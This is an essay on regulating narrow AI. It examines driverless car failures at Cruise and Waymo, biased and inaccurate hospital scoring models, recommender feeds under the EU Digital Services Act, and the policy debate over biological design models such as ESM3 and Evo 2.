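On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software had lost track of her and misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

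Cruise told officials and reporters about the first impact but did not explain the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

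The crash happened under conditions in which the car was approved to drive. California had by then allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and the car was on an ordinary city street at an ordinary speed. Nothing about the weather, the road or the time would have required it to stop driving.

A safety feature injured the woman a second time when it made Cruise's car pull over after the collision. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, and the EU rules also require a car to attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident. But the safest place to stop depends on what has just happened, and Cruise's car had misidentified that. When a car must stop safely at the limits of its approved conditions, how well it does so depends on how accurately it detects and interprets its surroundings.

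### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

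Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car waiting for a school bus would then sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Engineers had not foreseen how the two pieces of software would interact. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles provided no evidence about the fault because they came before the release.

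Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pick-up and drop-off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied.

Waymo cars were still driving in Austin at those times in the new year. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, one stopped for a bus that was loading students and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate.

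In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

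These failures also happened inside the domain. The January incident happened on a dry street in clear daylight, in a city Waymo serves. Unlike the Cruise crash, it involved a routine situation, since buses stop on the road every school day and the law on them is simple. A system with a narrow task in an open world does encounter situations nobody planned for, but the school-bus case shows that it can also fail in one its developers planned for, after an update meant to improve something else.

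The problem would not have shown up in crash statistics, because there were no crashes. A comparison with average drivers might even have made it seem acceptable, since five human drivers passed the same bus that January morning.

The domain did prove useful in two other recalls. In spring 2026 Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps before it had a permanent fix. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports that in June it restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. A defined domain has a real safety advantage because an operator can shrink it within days. Austin's schools were asking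 for a similar restriction. But someone first has to find out which conditions to exclude, and the companies learned this from cars already on public roads.

### Cars built on general models

Developers have begun to use general models to help cars cope with the unexpected. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving system built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. EMMA takes camera images and written directions and produces the car's planned path as text. In December 2025 Waymo said its cars' software included a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) that it had trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A system trained only on driving data may classify the lane as clear, while a model with broad knowledge of fires has some basis for choosing another route.

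Whether such a car is still narrow depends on the definition. The passenger gets a system that does one job in a stated area, but Wang and colleagues would presumably still class a driving model made from Gemini as general, like the railway's ticket chatbot. The European Commission's guidelines would probably not count it as general if driving is all it does well. The car's approval rules are the same under either definition because they apply whatever model is inside.

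Using a general model in a driverless car weakens the case for accepting less evidence of safety. The model's knowledge and behaviour come partly from training data that the carmaker may never have seen, and fine-tuning it for one task can change its behaviour in other ways. Miles already driven on the road are still evidence, because they test the whole car, but they are weaker evidence after the developer replaces the underlying model. The new model's behaviour around a stopped school bus, for example, would need testing again.

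## How one error in a patient-scoring algorithm spread across hospitals

When hospital software ranks a sick patient too low, the error is harder to notice than a driverless car passing a stopped school bus, which a bystander or a camera may catch. The patient never hears about the extra help that someone healthier received. American health systems relied for years on software with this fault. It was a narrow system that did its stated task well.

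The software picked patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

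### Predicting cost to find need

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, drugs and bills, to predict their total medical costs for the next. It did not use race. Health systems treated predicted cost as a measure of need. They automatically considered patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and the software prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

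Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

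Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, distance from a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination can each keep an insured person from getting treatment. The algorithm correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less, but the hospital mistook the lower costs for a sign of better health.

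A buyer who tested how well the algorithm predicted patients' costs, its stated task, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. More tests of the same kind would only have made the buyer more confident. One argument for requiring less evidence for narrow systems is that they have an obvious target to test, but here that target, cost, was the wrong one. The eye-screening trial avoided this mistake by checking the software's answers against whether patients had the disease.

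### How much a correction would change

The study's best-known figure, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They could do this because they already knew how ill everyone had turned out to be, which a working algorithm has to predict.

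A second experiment better indicates what a real repair could do. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each predicted, and looked at the patients each ranked in the top 3%.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
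| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The algorithm became better at identifying sick patients, which is presumably the purpose of a care programme, though it was less accurate at identifying expensive ones.

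Doctors had the final say on enrolment, so in principle they could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, a leading maker of electronic health records, had a simpler problem: it was poor at its stated task of predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high.

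*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2,552 stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| 35,903 stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because only 183 of them were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

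Researchers usually measure the performance of a model like this by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The sepsis model got 0.63 at Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. According to the review, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

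Epic disputed the Michigan result, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One Michigan researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified cases from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). So both systems had learned from financial records used as a proxy for illness.

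Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. The old version counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it sometimes alerted doctors to infections they were already treating. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site.

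That is a real improvement, but most of the alarms are still false. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case starting within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it judged the model once per patient, but 0.62 when it judged each prediction separately. The second figure is closer to what a nurse looking at the screen has to work with. No multi-site study has yet shown that the new version saves lives.

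### Three screeners or three copies

A system's error count doesn't show how the errors are spread among people, and that spread changes when many institutions use the same system.

Suppose 1,000 people who deserve a loan each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 20% of them. In one town, the banks use three models whose errors are independent. In another, they all use the same model.

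| Wrongful refusals per person | Three independent models | Three copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| Three | 8 | 200 |

Each town has 600 wrongful refusals in total. With independent models, the chance that all three banks refuse the same good applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so eight people end up without a loan. With copies of one model, all three banks refuse the same 200 good applicants, so applying to another bank can't help them.

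Researchers call the second town's arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures its effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. The first town scores 1 and the second scores 25.

Real markets fall between the two towns. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked at commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all misunderstood 12.9%. Updates did little to fix these shared errors. When one company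 improved its system, only about 10% of the gains were on examples that both rivals also got wrong, though such examples made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

Algorithms may not be to blame for this. Toups and colleagues also compared skin-disease models with dermatologists, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. However, only the models' results overlapped more for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Independent screeners also have a drawback that isn't shown in the table, because someone who should be refused gets three separate chances to be accepted by mistake.

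General-purpose models could also produce a monoculture if many products are built on one of them, but the evidence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people, while sharing an underlying general model had this effect only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted it.

### Does monoculture exclude more people?

A shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), two firms hire one person each, in turn. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgement and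 that both would sensibly adopt, even though they would hire better people on average without it.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics of monoculture overstate their case. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs. If three people apply for two posts, one will miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or two. A shared algorithm changes who misses out, and it may or may not be harder on a particular group. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, even find some benefits, such as a smaller advantage for applicants who send out more applications.

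I think this reply is right about jobs and much weaker about loans or sepsis alerts.

A bank can lend to everyone who meets its cutoff, and an alert for one patient doesn't prevent an alert for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when each institution applies a fixed cutoff, independent algorithms approve more people than a shared one. But care programmes, like jobs, have limited places. The cost algorithm probably didn't reduce the number of patients who got help, but it gave many of the places to the wrong people.

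Buying from different vendors might not have prevented this. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals with different software could therefore have made the same mistake about the same kind of patient, and comparing results would have reassured them. A patient who moved to another health system might not have got an independent second opinion either.

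### Easy to fix, slow to find

The best argument for going easier on narrow systems is that their errors are simpler to find and repair. The cost algorithm supports the second half of this. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. They kept the same inputs and training process. A general chatbot that ranked the same patients badly would have no single prediction target to replace. (The 84% comes from an experiment. The paper describes plans to put the change into a later product, and other companies' algorithms would have needed their own repairs.)

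Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect, since the results all trace back to one ranking. Someone still has to examine those results. The hospital's scores went back to 2013 and the study came out in October 2019, so the error went unreported for about six years. The industry openly predicted cost, and researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The manufacturer had enough data to confirm the problem once someone pointed it out. Outsiders rarely have such data. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, along with data on the patients' later health, and they describe this access as unusual.

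The sepsis model was released in 2018, but its weakness did not come out until the Michigan study in June 2021. Any hospital using the model could have compared its alerts with the hospital's own sepsis cases. Outside researchers had less information, and Physician's Weekly (2021) reported that the Michigan team criticised the industry's reliance on confidential performance documents that had not been peer reviewed. The new version also spread slowly. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original, three years after Epic replaced it.

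These histories support a looser standard before release only where someone with access to the data has a duty to check the system after release against the outcome that matters to patients. Without that duty, a narrow system's errors may last for years even if they are easy to find in theory.

### Who tests the models now

Hospitals do more of this checking than they used to, though not consistently. A University of Minnesota team analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

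Hospitals' use of predictive AI has grown since, reaching 71% of hospitals in 2024, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025). Most of these hospitals said they evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. The market is also concentrated. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI* reports that 80% of hospitals used models from the company that supplies their health records. The same arrangement put one sepsis model into hundreds of hospitals.

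Federal regulators have mostly tried to help hospitals test AI tools themselves. By early 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services required developers of certified health-record software to give users information for evaluating the software's AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. This information helps hospitals that have analysts who can use it, but it would have helped less with the cost algorithm, because the industry already knew the algorithm's target. The FDA's looser guidance on decision-support software may also leave more of the testing to hospitals.

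In the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test their models locally. Local testing matters because the right alert level can differ between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases with the new version of the sepsis model, the University of Michigan had to set the alert level at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting without testing it could miss far more cases than it expected.

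## Recommendation feeds and rules triggered by number of users

Each hospital that bought the sepsis model could have tested it on its own patients first. A social media company can release a narrow system to tens of millions of people with no buyer in between to test it, and can change it overnight.

A recommender chooses which posts or videos each user sees and in what order. For every candidate item, it predicts what the user will do, such as watch to the end or tap "like". A formula combines these predictions into a score, and the items with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. A recommender does only this, so it is narrow AI by most definitions.

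### How one weight changes a feed

Suppose a video app scores each video as the predicted viewing time in seconds plus w times the chance that the user will tap a "more like this" button, where w is a weight the company chooses.

| Video | Predicted viewing time | Chance of a tap | Score if w = 200 | Score if w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 20 seconds | 10% | 40 | 50 |
| Tearful confession | 40 seconds | 2% | 44 | 46 |

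The confession ranks first at a weight of 200, the two videos tie at 250, and the cooking lesson ranks first at 300. The model's predictions are the same in each case, so a test of its accuracy would not detect the change.

Most users' top two videos won't be this close. But if the new weight changes the first video for only one user in 100, that is 450,000 people on an app with 45 million users.

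These numbers are invented, but regulators are now arguing about the same choice. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. In the example, that means raising w. Viewing time is a proxy for what people want, much as cost was for illness in the patient-scoring algorithm, but people sometimes watch things they would rather not see again.

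### The 45 million line

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Once the Commission designates a service as "very large", the company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its design, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. It must also pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to some data and offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

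These duties apply whatever technique the service uses, so a service whose feed ran on a short list of handwritten rules would have the same duties as one that used a neural network. The DSA also uses "systemic risk" differently from the AI Act. In the DSA, it depends on how much of the population a service could affect, while the AI Act applies the term only to the most capable general-purpose models.

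Amazon challenged the threshold in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) and lost in the General Court of the European Union. Amazon argued that online shops are not connected like banks, where one failure can spread to the others. The court replied that the DSA addresses harm to a large part of society, and that such harm can occur without spreading from one company to another.

Amazon also wanted legislators to use qualitative criteria. The Commission had considered some, such as a platform's effect on society and the economy, but concluded that judging each case would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. The court accepted this. Its press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), calls the distinction by user numbers "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate". That standard is easy to meet, so the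 judgment establishes that the threshold is lawful but doesn't show that it is the best one available.

### Enforcement against addictive design

In 2026 the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about how feeds hold people's attention. The first two are in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

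| Date | Service | Alleged failures | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Ignored signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night; screen-time tools are easy to dismiss | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Did not properly assess autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations; parental controls take too much skill and effort | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less focused on engagement |
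| 6 November | TikTok | Did not properly assess or reduce "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Rank by stated preferences instead of viewing time |

None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", according to DW, and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide the November case around April 2028.

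The November case is the most relevant to narrow AI. Commission officials said they chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. They analysed about 20,000 of them with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and used TikTok's internal documents, but said they didn't need the exact algorithm. In their view, one video about dieting may be harmless, but a hundred in a row may be damaging. They also found that TikTok's remedies don't work well. For example, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

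If they are right, counting errors per use would miss the harm. A tester could check 30,000 separate recommendations, find nothing wrong and conclude that the recommender was safe. To find it, the tester would need to follow whole sequences of videos, and each sequence depends on how the user reacts.

TikTok's own risk assessment has a similar gap. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company's main safeguard spaces out videos that its rules allow but that may be harmful in bulk. TikTok rated the remaining risk "medium", citing how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

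TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had made design changes to limit repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with everyone else would directly test whether the changes helped. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, and senators have demanded answers from the company. One death can't show what the changes would have prevented, but TikTok, unlike outsiders, had the data to estimate their effect across millions of users.

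The Commission's legal case also has a weakness. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out that the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission could have published guidelines first, as it did for the protection of minors, but it went straight to enforcement. A court might decide that the companies could not have known what the law required, because the DSA describes their duties vaguely even though it is precise about which companies have them. The proposed KIDS Act would be more specific, since it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

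### What the experiments found

The strongest experiments on feeds mostly concern politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

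That experiment could measure only the effect of taking an algorithm away from people used to it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the study.

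The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
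| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

The most likely explanation is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds but 11% in algorithmic ones, which also contained more posts from conservatives and from political activists. Users who were new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Other participants had probably made such choices long before the study, and switching the algorithm off didn't undo them. This might also be why the Meta experiment found no effect.

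As a remedy, the DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and a chronological feed is an obvious way to do that. This evidence also suggests that switching to one may do little for people if the algorithm has already shaped which accounts they follow.

The results for switching the algorithm on come from only 1,206 people, all of whom had been using the chronological feed, which isn't X's default. They may react differently from other users. The estimates are also imprecise. The 5.5-point effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The same experiment could come out differently on another platform, since X's algorithm and owner may affect the results.

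Another independent team used a browser extension to reorder X's algorithmic feed, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down. The reordering affected how people felt about their political opponents. But the researchers chose the new order themselves, so their experiment measured what a feed can do to its users, not what X's own feed was doing to them.

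None of these experiments tests the Commission's main concern. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being in the X study, but its participants were about 50 years old on average, so the result offers little reassurance about 14-year-olds who watch short videos at midnight. The Commission relies instead on internal documents, interviews with experts and a review of other research. These may well be enough to show that a company assessed its risks badly, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm the feeds cause.

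Experiments that compare users of one platform also miss effects on society as a whole. If politicians become more aggressive because aggression does well on X, voters in both groups hear the same speeches, so comparing the groups can't detect the change. A null result therefore doesn't rule out such large-scale effects, which the DSA is meant to address.

### Court findings on platform design

American courts had also found Meta liable for addictive design by July 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama, though Commission officials told reporters that the settlement doesn't cover the recommender as thoroughly as their own case does.

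A finding of liability means that a company failed in a legal duty to the people in that case, on the evidence at that trial. It doesn't measure a feed's effect on the average user. A court can rightly hold a company responsible for serious harm to one teenager even if most teenagers are unaffected, and a small average effect on millions of people might never give any of them a case worth bringing. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

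### Reach compared with generality

A company can count its users far more easily than anyone can count the tasks a model performs. Amazon published its own user count and never disputed that it was over the threshold, and nobody had to decide whether recommending books and recommending shoes are the same task.

The number of users also indicates how many people a fault could harm, which generality does not. A recommender with 45 million users is as narrow as one with 45,000, so a looser standard for narrow AI would treat them alike, even though the same fault would harm about a thousand times as many people on the larger service.

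The same threshold can apply to general AI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT qualified because 159.1 million people in the EU used its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these are only some of its European users, and that it isn't clear how far the duties extend to chats that don't involve search. Counting users therefore requires first deciding where one service ends and another begins.

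The larger drawback is delay. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025, already more than two and a half times the threshold. The new duties start in January 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Part of the delay came from a legal question about whether a chatbot that writes answers counts as a search engine. But even a prompt regulator has to wait until a tenth of the population is using a service, and by then people may have followed accounts or formed habits that a later correction won't reverse.

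Smaller services have only the DSA's basic duties. An app with two million users, most of them teenagers with eating disorders, could do more harm than a shopping site with 50 million customers and still not have to assess its systemic risks.

A threshold based on reach works best when each user can suffer or cause only limited harm, so that total harm grows with the number of users. It fails when one user can cause a catastrophe, because a tool with only 500 users could help one of them kill thousands of people and still fall far below a threshold of 45 million users.

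## Biological design models and catastrophic risk within one field

Biology is the usual example of a subject dangerous enough that a tool with few users could do enormous harm. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones. Models that design proteins and DNA are probably the best candidates. They can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email, but some researchers worry that they could help a skilled attacker make a disease deadlier.

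### What ESM3 and Evo 2 do

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, shape and function. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain that they trained it by hiding parts of known proteins and adjusting the model until it filled the gaps well. Developers use the same method to train language models to guess hidden words. A scientist can give ESM3 a fragment of a protein, or keywords for the function the protein should have, and the model generates the rest.

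The team tested ESM3 on green fluorescent proteins, which biologists use to see what is happening inside cells. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the researchers first made 96 of the model's designs in the laboratory. They found one that glowed and was unlike any protein in nature, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. They had the model continue from that design, made another 96, and found one about as bright as a natural fluorescent protein. It differs from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions. The researchers estimate that evolution would need more than 500 million years to produce that much difference.

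Medicine is the more important use. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on the COVID spike protein, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts that researchers also used protein models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the pandemic.

Evo 2 does for DNA roughly what ESM3 does for proteins. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest helps control when and where genes are active, and *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes this as the main thing a genome model can study but a protein model can't. In tests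 on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. It needed no extra training for the task, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It can also write new DNA sequences as long as a simple bacterium's genome. Its developers released the whole model, including the training data.

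Whether these models are narrow depends on how one counts their tasks. A lawyer would see ESM3 as doing one thing, working with proteins, while a biologist would see predicting a protein's shape, predicting its function and designing a new enzyme as different jobs that used to need different tools. Developers train both models much as they train a general language model, on broad data with no particular task in mind.

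### Skilled attackers and unskilled ones

If a model can predict which changes would make a virus more dangerous, vaccine makers can use its predictions to prepare, but someone else could use the same predictions to try to make those changes.

At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on, some participants worried most about general language models, which can give more people the knowledge to attempt an attack. Others worried about specialised design tools, which might increase what experts can do. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead thought in 2024 that novices were unlikely to use these tools successfully, since doing so takes skill in both biology and programming.

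That barrier is weaker if a general model can operate the specialised one. Halstead expected this eventually, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats it as a present concern. AI agents can now plan, use outside software and complete long workflows on their own, so a person might describe a goal in plain English and have the agent run the design tool. The tool is still as narrow as before, but an assessment that looked at it alone and assumed only experts could use it would be out of date.

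### How ESM3 escapes the EU's systemic-risk duties

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 escapes the AI Act's duties on systemic risk because those duties apply only to models that count as general-purpose. They argue that it nonetheless poses the kind of danger the law was written to address.

Some of the Act's text favours covering ESM3. The preamble includes lower barriers to developing biological weapons among the systemic risks. An annex of criteria for designating a model gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs or outputs. Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, is above the size that the preamble treats as a sign of generality.

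But the Act doesn't say whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose. The preamble's examples are text, audio, images and video. ESM3 fails the Commission's indicative test because it generates proteins instead of language or pictures, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among those that aren't general-purpose.

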